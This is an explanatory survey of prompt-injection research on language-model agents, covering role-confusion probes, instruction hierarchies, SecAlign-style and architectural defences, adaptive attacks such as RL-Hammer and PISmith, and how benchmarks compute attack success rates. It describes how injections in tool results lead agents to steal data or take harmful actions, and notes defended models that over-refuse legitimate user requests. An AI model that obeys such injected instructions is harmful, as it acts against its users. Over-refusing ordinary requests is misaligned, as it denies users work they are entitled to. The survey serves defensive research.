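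*Steering role confusion*, a forum post from a July 2026 research programme, returns to the agent experiment and gets a much clearer result. It compares the vectors for one command after a claim that the user had written it with those after a claim that it was tool output. The average difference between the two sets gives a direction from "tool" to "user". Adding this direction to the vectors of the command labelled as tool output raised the success rate from nearly 0% to nearly 80%. Subtracting it from the vectors of the command labelled as user text lowered the rate almost to 0%.

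The text did not change in these tests, so the change in the vectors must have caused the change in behaviour. This is the best evidence so far that role confusion is a cause and not only a symptom. However, it comes from one model, with 50 runs at each setting. The direction also captures everything that differed between the two versions. Role is the most likely explanation, but the vectors may also have carried other effects of the wording.

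### What models do when instructions conflict

Researchers can also study roles without looking inside a model, by giving it contradictory instructions and seeing which it follows. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Control Illusion* with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They put one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. For example, the system prompt might require at least ten sentences when the user asked for fewer than five. They combined 100 writing tasks with six such conflicts and tested each conflict with the instructions both ways round, for a total of 1,200 test cases.

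The models followed one of these instructions between 74.8% and 90.8% of the time when it was given alone. When two conflicted, the models followed the system prompt, on average, between 9.6% of the time (a small Qwen model) and 45.8% (GPT-4o mini). Some of the remaining replies followed neither the system prompt nor the user. When Geng and colleagues added a sentence to the system prompt saying that the model must always follow the prompt's rule, the highest rate was 63.8%, from GPT-4o.

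The models also had biases that affected the outcome more than the role tags did. All six tended to write in lower case rather than capitals, regardless of which message contained which instruction. They seldom mentioned that the instructions conflicted. Llama 3.1 70B did so most often, in only about a fifth of its replies.

These tests covered simple formatting rules in single exchanges, and the user was not an attacker. They also cannot show why a model ignored the system prompt. The model might have represented the roles wrongly, or represented them correctly but not given the system prompt priority.

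To connect the two kinds of evidence, Ye and colleagues built 160 conflicts from the *Control Illusion* prompts and ran them on gpt-oss-20b. The ratio of Systemness to Userness scored 0.74 at predicting whether the user's instruction would override the system prompt, where 0.5 is chance. The number of tokens in the prompt scored only 0.59. Role confusion seems to explain some of these failures, but a score of 0.74 leaves many unexplained.

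### Pasted text without a boundary

*Control Illusion* tested models that are now two years old, and probes are mostly limited to open-weight models. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested 20 models, including recent commercial ones, on a more everyday problem. A user asks for an edit, pastes in some text, and then types a casual remark on the next line. Everything is in one user message, so the model has to infer where the pasted text ends without a role tag to mark it.

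Every model sometimes included the remark in the edited text. In one example, the user remarked, "I barely slept last night", and DeepSeek V4 Pro began a sentence in the edited post with "After a sleepless night". Across 300 editing tasks, the error rate ranged from 7.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 66.7% for OLMo 2 32B. These rates include only the errors that automatic scoring detected, and Panthi and colleagues had not finished checking how many it missed.

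A blank line before the remark did not significantly reduce the error in any model, but explicit markers around the pasted text significantly reduced it in 19 of the 20 models. With markers, the rate fell from 19.0% to 2.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32.0% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Explicit boundaries therefore help considerably, though they don't eliminate the error. This is another reason to think that labels affect models.

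Style also mattered. When Panthi and colleagues replaced the casual remark with one that matched the pasted text, such as a code comment below a piece of code, the error became significantly more common in 17 models. In the code examples, Claude Opus 4.8 never included the casual remark but included the matching one 81% of the time. However, the two remarks also differed in meaning, and a human editor might also assume that a code comment belonged with the code.

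The results suggest that large commercial models also judge where text came from partly by whether it fits the surrounding text. They are weak evidence of how often an injection would succeed, because no one was attacking these models and the remarks contained no requests.

### Recognising a role or recognising an attack

The commercial models in the related agent test followed almost none of the standard injections, which seems hard to reconcile with widespread role confusion. Ye and colleagues explain this by distinguishing role perception from attack memorisation. An agent that ignores an instruction on a web page to upload a password file may have identified the page as tool output, or it may only have recognised a common attack from its training data.

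Only role perception would protect a model from unfamiliar attacks. An attacker can change the wording or the request itself, but the text still comes from a web page. A model that relies on memorised attacks can resist only those similar to ones it has seen. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) had already questioned whether published defences do more than make models memorise known triggers.

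Ye and colleagues base their case for memorisation on their probes, which found that models perceive roles poorly, and on earlier research in which human attackers reached success rates close to 100% against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores. One would expect this if the models had memorised the kinds of attack in the benchmarks.

But a model could also resist an attack by keeping track of the user's task, without perceiving roles or having memorised similar attacks. An agent summarising a web page might decline to upload a file because uploading has nothing to do with the summary. The evidence for role confusion is therefore stronger than the evidence that memorisation explains the models' successes.

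Memorisation also causes problems for users, because a model that learns to treat every request to upload a file as suspicious may refuse when its own user makes one. Ye and colleagues argue that this moves control from the user to the model's judgement of what looks dangerous. With reliable role perception, the model could accept the user's request and ignore the same request in a web page.

According to charlescye, models can become somewhat better at resisting injections when told to look for them, but he is unsure whether this improves their perception of roles or only makes them more alert to odd-looking text. It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour which of the two a defence has improved.

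A model can also recognise an injection and still fail to resist it. Gupta and Tembey describe an experiment in which Dong and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They examined 634 steps where the agent had encountered an injection and a probe had detected this in the model's vectors. In 47.0% of these steps, the model explicitly noted the risk but did nothing to defend against it. A model that identified every role correctly might fail in the same way, unless its training had also taught it which roles to obey.

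## How far can training or a new architecture separate instructions from data?

An attack success rate is a poor measure of separation. A model might refuse to upload a password file because the request looks dangerous, no matter who makes it. Zverev and colleagues therefore measured separation with harmless questions they call probes. They put each probe once in the instruction and once in the data, and compared the model's replies.

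### A test with harmless questions

In one example from their dataset, the task is to classify the sentiment of a short text about a disappointing product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The model should answer the probe as a second task when it is in the instruction, but treat it as one more sentence to classify when it comes at the end of the text.

Zverev and colleagues write the model as a function $g$ with two inputs, an instruction and some data. The function returns a probability for every possible reply. They define the separation score as

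$$\text{sep}_p(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\; \mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the task, $d$ is the data, $x$ is the probe, and the plus sign joins two texts. $\mathcal{D}$ is any measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over tasks, data and probes drawn from a distribution $p$. A model that joined its two inputs into one text would process the same text in both cases and score 0. The formula measures only how much the probe's position affects the output, so a model that answered probes in the data and ignored those in the instruction would also score well.

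Nobody can compute this score exactly, because a model has too many possible replies and providers often hide the probabilities. The computable version gives each probe a witness, a word that should appear in the reply if the model answers the probe and hardly ever otherwise. For the crows, the witness is "murder". Let $y_i^I$ be the reply when probe $i$ is in the instruction, $y_i^D$ the reply when it is in the data, and $w_i$ its witness. For $n$ probes,

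$$\widehat{\text{sep}} = \frac{\#\{i : w_i \in y_i^I \text{ and } w_i \notin y_i^D\}}{\#\{i : w_i \in y_i^I\}} \qquad \widehat{\text{uti}} = \frac{\#\{i : w_i \in y_i^I\}}{n}$$

where $\#$ counts the probes that meet the condition. The second quantity, utility, is the share of probes that the model executes as instructions.

Suppose a model executes 800 of 1,000 probes when they are in the instructions, so its utility is 80%. If it does not execute 200 of those 800 when they are in the data, its separation is 200/800, or 25%. It executes the other 600 in both places.

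The separation and utility scores need to be read together. Suppose a model executed only 100 of 1,000 probes when they were in the instructions, and ignored 90 of those 100 when they were in the data. It would have a separation of 90% but a utility of 10%. Its high separation might only mean that it tends to ignore extra questions.

The dataset, SEP (short for "Should it be Executed or Processed?"), has 9,160 items. Zverev and colleagues wrote 30 tasks and 100 probes by hand, and used GPT-4 to expand the tasks into 300 subtasks with matching instructions and data. They placed each probe randomly at the beginning or end of the text. Checking for a single word takes little compute, but Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, found that it did not reliably show whether an attack had succeeded. They added two other models as judges, asked each three times, and counted a success only if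 all six answers agreed.

### The first scores

Zverev and colleagues tested nine models, most from 2023 or 2024. None had a dedicated input for data, so the researchers put the instruction in the system prompt and the data in the user message. This is a harsh test because developers train models to respond to user messages.

Without any mitigation, separation scores ranged from 13.3% for Phi-3-mini to 73.2% for Gemma-2B. Larger models were not better, with GPT-4 scoring 20.8% and GPT-3.5 scoring 56.6%. The researchers suspect that small models struggle to do two tasks at once and skip the probe, while larger models do both. Gemma-2B fits this explanation, because it executed only 36.7% of the probes even when they were in the instruction.

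The researchers then tried three remedies. First, for each model, they chose the best of several prompt templates that told it to follow only the instructions in a marked block. Second, they searched automatically for a string of up to 20 tokens that improved separation. Third, they fine-tuned the models, training them further on new examples to prefer replies that ignored the probes in the data. The last two methods require access to the weights, so the averages below cover only the seven open-weight models.

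| Average of seven open-weight models | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Chosen prompt | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Optimised string | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning improved separation most but greatly reduced utility. Llama 2 7B's separation score rose from 44.3% to 93.3%, but its utility fell from 83.3% to 16.5% because it became much worse at answering the probes even when they were genuine instructions.

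GPT-4 seemed to be an exception to this trade-off. With the best prompt, its separation rose from 20.8% to 95.3% and its utility from 83.3% to 96.6%. Zverev and colleagues advise caution because GPT-4 was used to help create the dataset, which may have given it an unfair advantage. Even with this prompt, it executed hundreds of probes in the data despite instructions not to.

They concluded that a solution would probably need new approaches, such as a change of architecture, but acknowledged that better fine-tuning might preserve utility. Later research has tried both.

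### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI has trained its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which is more flexible than strict separation. The hierarchy ranks the sources of instructions and determines which the model should follow when they conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources from most to least trusted as the system, the developer, the user and tools.

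Wallace and colleagues introduced this kind of training in 2024. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), they trained models to follow lower-priority instructions that were compatible with higher-priority ones, and to ignore those that conflicted with them or asked for an unrelated task. An email assistant trained this way should accept a user's request for shorter summaries, but not a stranger's request for the user's passwords.

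It is hard to teach a model which instructions take priority. A model that gives the wrong reply may have misjudged the priorities, or it may have been unable to follow the right instruction. It can also learn to refuse too often, because refusing scores well whenever it is the correct response. Guo and colleagues built a training set to reduce these problems and generated new attacks during training. This raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%, with little loss of ability.

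OpenAI also trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a hierarchy. This is the model in which role probes showed that user text inside tool tags still looked mostly like user text. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on InjecAgent, a benchmark that puts injections in simulated tool results. None of the benchmark's own attacks succeeded. These attacks are static, meaning they were written in advance and are not revised for the target.

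The researchers then used RL-Hammer, an adaptive attack that trains a second language model to write injections and rewards it when the target follows them. After training, this attacker succeeded against gpt-oss-20b on 95% of goals that were not in its training data. Another attacker, trained against the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, succeeded on 36%. Training a model to follow an instruction hierarchy may therefore stop familiar injections but leave many others that work.

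### Giving data its own role

In 2024, *StruQ* proposed putting untrusted content in a separate message type from the user's. A developer adds an "input" role to the chat template, and the email assistant's software puts every email in that role. The software must also prevent an email from closing its own message and opening a trusted one. The developer then fine-tunes the model on simulated injections to follow only the instructions outside that role.

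*SecAlign* (2024) trains the model on pairs of good and bad replies. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a user who asks for a recipe for the dish named in the data, which contains the word "omelette" and a question about the origins of yoga. The good reply is an omelette recipe, and the bad one is a history of yoga.

The training method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

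$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_{\text{good}}) - r(y_{\text{bad}})\,]\big), \qquad r(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the input with the injection, and $r(y)$ measures how much more likely the reply $y$ has become since training began. $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ those of the original model. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the method discourages departures from the original. The quantity falls when the recipe becomes more likely than it was in the original model and the history of yoga becomes less likely.

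SecAlign made a larger model much worse at agent tasks. Chen and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.3 70B and tested the result on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks with tools. Without any attack, the original model completed 59.8% of the tasks and the SecAlign version completed 6.2%.

One cause was that SecAlign always put the simulated injection at the end of the data, so a model could do well in training by ignoring the last instruction it read. In an AgentDojo task, the last instruction is often the user's request. When a user asked one model trained this way to read a file of notices from a landlord and adjust the rent payment, it returned an empty reply.

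Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data and trains on the original model's own replies instead of an older model's. With both changes, the 70B model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks when nobody attacked it, up from 59.8% for the original model, and static attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7%. The rise in completed tasks seems to be specific to this model, which had often failed to produce usable tool calls.

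Chen and colleagues also tested whether their model could still process instructions as text, which is close to what separation should mean in practice. When asked to paraphrase commands without carrying them out, the model did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model.

They also ran the SEP probes, strengthened with six attack techniques, and reported how often the attacks succeeded. This rate is different from the separation score, and lower is better. The attacks succeeded 99.7% of the time against the original Llama model and 4.0% against the Meta-SecAlign version. Through a simulated tool, they succeeded 52.6% of the time against GPT-5 and 74.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. But on AgentDojo, where the injections ask for harmful actions, the rates for these two commercial models were 0.2% and 2.3%.

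Both models therefore seem to resist harmful requests in data much better than harmless questions. This could be because they recognise attacks more reliably than roles, as Ye and colleagues suspect. But the tests differed in other ways, and developers may care less about whether a model answers a harmless question in its data.

### What separation costs

Meta-SecAlign's largest loss on eight utility benchmarks was 2.7 percentage points, which suggests that the trade-off in the 2024 tests was partly a result of poor training. Shilov and colleagues found other losses that did not appear in these benchmarks. They gave the 70B model school mathematics problems, each after one worked example. The original Llama solved 93.7%, but the Meta-SecAlign version solved only 2.0%, often because it answered the example instead of the final question.

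Their results partly conflict with the earlier ones. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, the Meta-SecAlign model scored 16.1% in their tests when given five worked examples, while Chen and colleagues had reported 67.6%. The original model's scores also differed between the two papers, at 56.3% and 67.7%, so the two groups probably formatted the examples differently. If so, the defence is sensitive to formatting that an ordinary user might change without thinking.

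The model also had trouble with multi-turn conversations. In one test, a user asked about Thai food and supplied data that named chocolate chip cookies, but the model wrote a recipe for pad thai. When the user then asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, the model said it was time to get back to cooking and continued the recipe. Across 100 three-turn conversations, it followed 43% of the instructions in the second turn when that turn contained the data, while the original model followed at least 97% throughout.

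Shilov and colleagues attribute such failures to narrow training data, which consisted of single questions and answers. More varied examples might remove them. Even with better training, a model that strictly separates instructions from data could not do tasks such as following an installation manual.

### Attacks that adapt to the training

Tests with static attacks overstated how well these defences work. In Peng and colleagues' tests on Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign reduced the success rate of static SEP attacks from 99.4% to 28.9%. But it barely helped against PISmith, another method that trains an attacker for each target. At least one of ten PISmith attempts succeeded on 94.0% of the test examples with the defence, compared with 97.9% for the original model.

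An attacker who has the weights can also search directly for a string that makes the model obey an injected instruction. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.3 70B, this attack succeeded 98.1% of the time against the original model, 53.8% with SecAlign and 47.1% with Meta-SecAlign. The *SecAlign* paper had already cautioned that SecAlign was not a standalone solution, and the Meta-SecAlign paper acknowledges that strong adaptive attacks still work.

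Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley who helped develop these defences have since proposed two explanations for their weakness. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out that direct preference optimisation compares the new model with the original one on the same injected input. The original often obeys the injection, so the method keeps the new model close to behaviour it is supposed to unlearn.

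SecPO changes the formula only by giving $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the input without the injection. In the omelette example, the original model is now very unlikely to write about yoga, so the new model must make that reply much less likely before training stops pushing against it. Training pushes hardest on examples where the injection most affected the original model.

The researchers also trained on stronger attacks. Another model repeatedly revised the injections during training, and the method kept the best of 240 candidates for each example. An adaptive attacker, given up to 800 attempts at each AgentDojo task, then succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against SecPO and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Performance on nine benchmarks of ordinary ability did not drop noticeably.

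SecOPD addresses a different weakness, which is that older methods judge a reply as a whole. A model may write the omelette recipe and then add a history of yoga. A single score for this reply cannot encourage the first half and discourage the second. Peng and colleagues instead take each token in the reply and ask how likely the original model would have been to write it if the injection had not been there. The feedback for token $t$ is

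$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z_t \mid \text{clean input}, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid \text{attacked input}, z_{<t})$$

where $z_t$ is the token and $z_{<t}$ is everything the model has written before it. The recipe receives favourable feedback and the history of yoga does not. PISmith succeeded on 9.0% of examples against the resulting model, and on 61.2% against one trained with a single score for each reply.

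These are large improvements, and the evidence for them is better than static tests could have provided. But the people who designed the defences also ran the tests, and Meta-SecAlign looked strong until others built better attacks. The main SecPO tests also assume that the attacker cannot use the model's weights, although Chen and colleagues have published them. They argue that attacks that use the weights produce unreadable strings that a separate filter can easily catch, but this protects only users who run such a filter.

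### Marking every data token

All of these methods rely on the model to carry information from a role tag to the text it labels. Another approach encodes each token's role in its vector before the first layer. The software already knows which text came from an email, so it can pass the model a list of roles alongside the tokens.

Instructional segment embedding, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, represents each token by its usual vector plus a learned vector for its role. The word "send" then has one vector in the user's request and a slightly different one in an email.

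*ASIDE*, a later paper led by Zverev, rotates the data vectors instead. The method takes the numbers in each vector two at a time, swaps them and changes one sign:

$$(a,\, b) \mapsto (-b,\, a)$$

The new vector has the same length as the old one and is at right angles to it. The model needs no additional weights, but the developer has to fine-tune it to use the difference.

Zverev and his co-authors fine-tuned six open-weight models on ordinary instructions, without simulated injections. ASIDE raised separation by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over standard models with the same training and explicit markers around the data. For Qwen3 8B, separation rose from 45.3% to 71.4% and utility from 58.9% to 66.3%. Mistral 7B had the largest gain in separation, but its utility on the SEP test fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. The researchers consider the drop an artefact of the test, because the model did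 slightly better on another benchmark.

The rotation also lowered the average success rate of a set of static injections hidden in ordinary text from 14.7% to 4.9%. To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers ran models trained with ASIDE but left the probes in the data unrotated. One model then executed the probes nearly twice as often, even though the text had not changed.

Segment embeddings did not consistently raise separation in the same experiments, and in Qwen3 8B they lowered it from 45.3% to 34.7%. Linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B suggest this is because the model loses the distinction in later layers. With either segment embeddings or ASIDE, a probe could tell instructions from data perfectly before the first layer. In later layers, its accuracy with segment embeddings fell to about the level of a standard model, while ASIDE preserved more of the difference. ASIDE's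 designers ran this comparison, so an independent test would be useful.

ASIDE was less successful with tools. Its designers had studied only single exchanges with a clear instruction and clear data. Shilov and colleagues, including three of ASIDE's designers, applied it to gpt-oss-20b and tried several ways to adapt it. The model could seldom make a usable tool call, and it completed at most 10% of AgentDojo tasks.

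### Reducing attention to untrusted text

Heads of Security changes how much a model attends to text from each source. Each layer has many attention heads, which perform the attention operation in parallel with different learned matrices. Some heads help the model follow instructions and others do different work, such as copying words. Shilov and colleagues give each head a set of gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply its attention to trusted text, untrusted text and role tags. For a given position in the sequence, the weight on token $j$ becomes

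$$\alpha_j = \frac{m_j e^{s_j}}{\sum_i m_i e^{s_i}}$$

where $s_j$ is the usual score from comparing the query with the key, and $m_j$ is the gate for that token's source. Suppose a head would have split its attention equally between the user's request and an email. With a gate of 1 for the request and 0.1 for the email, the weights become about 91% and 9%. A head that copies names from the email into the summary can keep its gate open.

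Training adjusts only these gates. Llama 3.3 70B needs 46,080 of them, while SecAlign adjusts 349 million numbers. Shilov and colleagues used the same training examples for both, but the gated model kept nearly all of its ability on questions with worked examples. They argue that the gated model has less capacity to learn accidental shortcuts.

The table shows success rates for adaptive attacks on the newer defences and on models trained with SecAlign or Meta-SecAlign. The tests and numbers of attempts differ between rows, so only figures within the same row are comparable.

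| Model and attack | SecAlign or Meta-SecAlign | Newer defence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith on SEP, 10 attempts | 94.0% | 9.0% (SecOPD) |
| Qwen3.6-27B, AgentDojo, 800 attempts | 78.8% | 8.8% (SecPO) |
| gpt-oss-20b, best RL-Hammer attacker | 85% | 10% (Heads of Security) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, best RL-Hammer attacker | 82% | 1% (Heads of Security) |

The RL-Hammer figures may make Heads of Security look more robust than it is. The best attacker against it had trained on the SecAlign model. The attacker trained on the gated gpt-oss-20b rarely succeeded, so it received few rewards to learn from. A better training method might find attacks that this one missed.

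An attacker with access to the weights did much better. Shilov and colleagues used 50 rounds of automated research to develop an attack against the gated gpt-oss-20b. The attack needed about three times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate against this model as against the original or the SecAlign version. On InjecAgent, reaching that rate against the gated model took about $3 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations per example, which one data-centre graphics processor can do in a few minutes.

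The gates can also make a model less useful. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with changing environments, the share of tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed when there was no attack fell from 33.7% to 18.3%. In a test that asked gpt-oss-20b to summarise emails and report any injections, the original model reported 11.0% of the injections and the gated model reported 3.1%. A user of the gated model would therefore be safer from those emails but less likely to learn about the injections.

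### A stronger label or a boundary?

The instruction hierarchy, SecAlign and its successors change a model's weights but not its architecture. StruQ's data role adds a tag to the chat template, and the model processes the tag like any other token. Segment embeddings, ASIDE and Heads of Security change the architecture so that the model's calculations use a record of each token's source that is separate from the text.

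This record prevents forgery, because an attacker who controls an email can't remove its rotation or open its gates by imitating a role tag.

But the record does not stop untrusted text from influencing the output. In ASIDE, a rotated token can still affect every token the model writes. Llama 3.1 8B reached a separation of 83.1% with this method. Of the probes it would have executed as instructions, it still executed about one in six when they appeared in the data. In Heads of Security, training determines the size of a gate, which can be very small but never exactly zero. A minority of heads learned to attend more to untrusted text.

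These methods all strengthen the cue that marks where text came from, or train the model to respond to it better. Pant and colleagues count the designs they exempt from their theorem as enforcement, but not soft markers like these.

A stronger cue can still be worth having. If an attack succeeds on 9% of examples instead of 94%, the attacker has to work harder and fewer users are exposed. But at either rate, a developer can't conclude that the next attack will fail, as they could with a parameterised query.

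Even a perfect boundary would not stop attacks that contain no instructions, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also notes. It would depend, too, on the software labelling the text correctly. If the recruiter pastes a candidate's CV into the chat box, the software will normally label it as the recruiter's words, and the hidden line in it will have the same authority as the recruiter's instructions.

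## How is an injection success rate computed?

Researchers have to choose what counts as a success and what counts as a try before they can compute a success rate. The 8.8% rate against SecPO, for example, came from an attacker with up to 800 attempts at each task. A model with the same rate against an attacker limited to one attempt per task would be much more vulnerable.

### Attempts and scenarios

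A scenario combines a user's task, an attacker's goal and a system. For example, a user asks the email assistant for a summary, and a stranger wants the assistant to forward the user's password-reset emails. An attempt is one run of the scenario with one version of the injected text.

Suppose researchers make $k$ attempts at each of $N$ scenarios. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if attempt $j$ at scenario $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. The success rate per attempt is

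$$\text{ASR}_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k} x_{ij}$$

The success rate per scenario after $k$ attempts counts a scenario as a success for the attacker if any of the $k$ attempts worked:

$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j \le k} x_{ij}$$

Some researchers report the attack resistance rate, ARR@$k$, the share of scenarios in which none of the first $k$ adaptive attempts succeeds. For the same attempts, it equals 1 minus ASR@$k$.

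The success rate per attempt and ASR@10 can differ widely. Suppose there are ten attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 5%. If all 50 successes are in the same five scenarios, ASR@10 is also 5%, but if they are in 50 different scenarios, it is 50%.

### From one attempt to a hundred

If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. Therefore

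$$\text{ASR@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. Sending 100 emails costs almost nothing, so a 1% success rate per attempt may offer little protection.

Real attempts are rarely independent, partly because some scenarios are harder than others. Suppose an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest. The average chance of success per attempt is 1%, and after 100 attempts at each scenario, the attack has still succeeded in only 1% of them. If the attack instead has a 10% chance in a tenth of the scenarios and no chance in the others, the average is again 1%, but after 100 attempts at each, it has succeeded in about 10% of them. When scenarios differ in this way, the formula overestimates the success rate, because many of the additional attempts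 go to scenarios where the attack has already succeeded or never can.

Repeating the same injection may also add little information when the replies barely vary. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable next token, so each repetition produces nearly the same reply.

An attacker who learns from failure can do much better than the formula predicts. If the chance starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, the attacker succeeds within ten attempts 43% of the time, compared with 9.6% for independent attempts. In one attack in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), a language model looks for patterns in how its earlier injections performed across all the test scenarios, so a failure in one scenario can help the attacker in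 another.

Training a model to improve an injection can greatly raise its success rate, and the original rate can't be used to calculate the new one. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) tested a simple injection template against Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, and it succeeded in 0.5% of scenarios. When they trained a small model to write an ending for the same template, using up to 260 queries per scenario, the rate rose to 58%.

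### What zero successes can show

If researchers run 100 independent trials and no attack succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. A true rate of $p$ would produce no successes with probability $(1-p)^{100}$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

The result is therefore compatible with a true success rate of about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 100 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

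For larger numbers of trials, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success. The bound covers only attacks like those in the test, so 3,000 failures of a static injection provide very little evidence about how often an adaptive one would succeed.

### Building the scenarios

InjecAgent and AgentDojo both put injections in tool results but test different parts of an agent's work. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review contains an instruction to book an appointment. The test starts after the agent has fetched the review and records what the agent does next.

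Thirty of the attacker instructions tell the agent to take a single harmful action, such as unlocking a door. The other 32 tell it to steal data, and these attacks count as successful only if the agent both retrieves the data and sends it to the attacker. GPT-4 retrieved the data in 32.7% of these cases and completed both steps in 31.9%.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses four simulated environments, each with its own tools and data, and pairs every user task in an environment with every attacker goal. The agent has to do the user's whole task, which can require up to 18 tool calls.

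| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

A single average over these cases can be misleading. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack environment, where the attacker controls much of the text that the tools return. One goal in the travel environment was never achieved. It required the agent to both book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker, and the agent often did only one. The set of cases has also changed since 2024, and the full benchmark in *Learning to Inject* has 949 cases.

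Zhan and colleagues found that an attack's success depended more on the user's request than on the injected instruction. Attacks worked more often in fields that can hold almost any text, such as the body of a tweet, than in more restricted ones, such as the name of a calendar event. A benchmark with many open-ended fields may therefore produce higher success rates for the same model.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count unusable outputs. In InjecAgent, some models wrote replies that did not follow the required format or repeated the user's tool call. Zhan and colleagues report one rate that excludes these replies and another that includes them. If a model gave unusable replies in 400 of 1,000 cases and carried out the attack in 150, its rate would be 25% excluding the unusable replies and 15% including them.

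### The attacker's text and the system's defences

InjecAgent has two versions of each attack. One contains only the attacker's instruction, and the other adds a fixed opening stating that it takes priority over everything before it. The opening raised the success rate against GPT-4 from 23.6% to 47.0% but lowered the rate against Claude 2 from 11.4% to 3.4%. Zhan and colleagues suggest that it can alert a model to the attack as well as make the instruction more forceful. Using the same text for every model is consistent, but it doesn't test each model against the attack that works best on it.

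Debenedetti and colleagues tried four wordings on GPT-4o. When they counted a case as a success if any of the four worked, the rate rose by 10% over the best single wording. They also varied what the attacker knew. A generic message succeeded in 45.8% of cases, and one with the correct names of the user and the model succeeded in 47.7%. Getting either name wrong cut the rate to about 23%.

The success rate also depends on where the injection is placed. In *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), moving an injection from the first line of some code to the last raised its success rate from 53% to 87%. In AgentDojo, injections near the end of a tool result also worked best.

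An injection success rate describes the whole system, including any defences around the model. In one AgentDojo defence, the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted text, and the software blocks all other tools. This lowered GPT-4o's rate to 7.5% without changing its weights. The defence cannot help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as it did in 17% of the cases.

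A measured rate may reflect defences that the tester did not choose. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr reached Claude 3.5 Sonnet through a service that added a filter from Amazon, so they measured the rate for the model and filter combined. The rate can also depend on how an agent calls tools. In InjecAgent, GPT-4 had a rate of 23.6% when a prompt explained how to use tools, while a version fine-tuned for tool use had a rate of 6.6%.

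### Who decides whether an attack succeeded?

AgentDojo runs a program for each attacker goal that checks the state of the environment, such as whether a particular email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred this to having a language model judge the outcome, because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

But a program can only check for evidence its author anticipated. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $500 invoice with an injection that tells the assistant to report a total of $50. The assistant makes its usual tool calls and still writes a summary, so a check on its actions would find nothing wrong.

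*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on the same runs. The benchmark has 40 tasks for agents that work through a command line, such as fixing a program or deploying a website, and 56 attacks hidden in places such as files and terminal output. The researchers ran each attack only on tasks with a suitable place for it. They collected 26,220 trajectories, or records of complete runs, from 19 models without added defences.

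A model judge, GPT-4o-mini, classified each trajectory by whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. An automatic check looked for concrete traces, such as a changed password file or a request to the attacker's server. On average across the models, the judge flagged 19.6% of trajectories as compromised and the automatic check flagged 15.4%.

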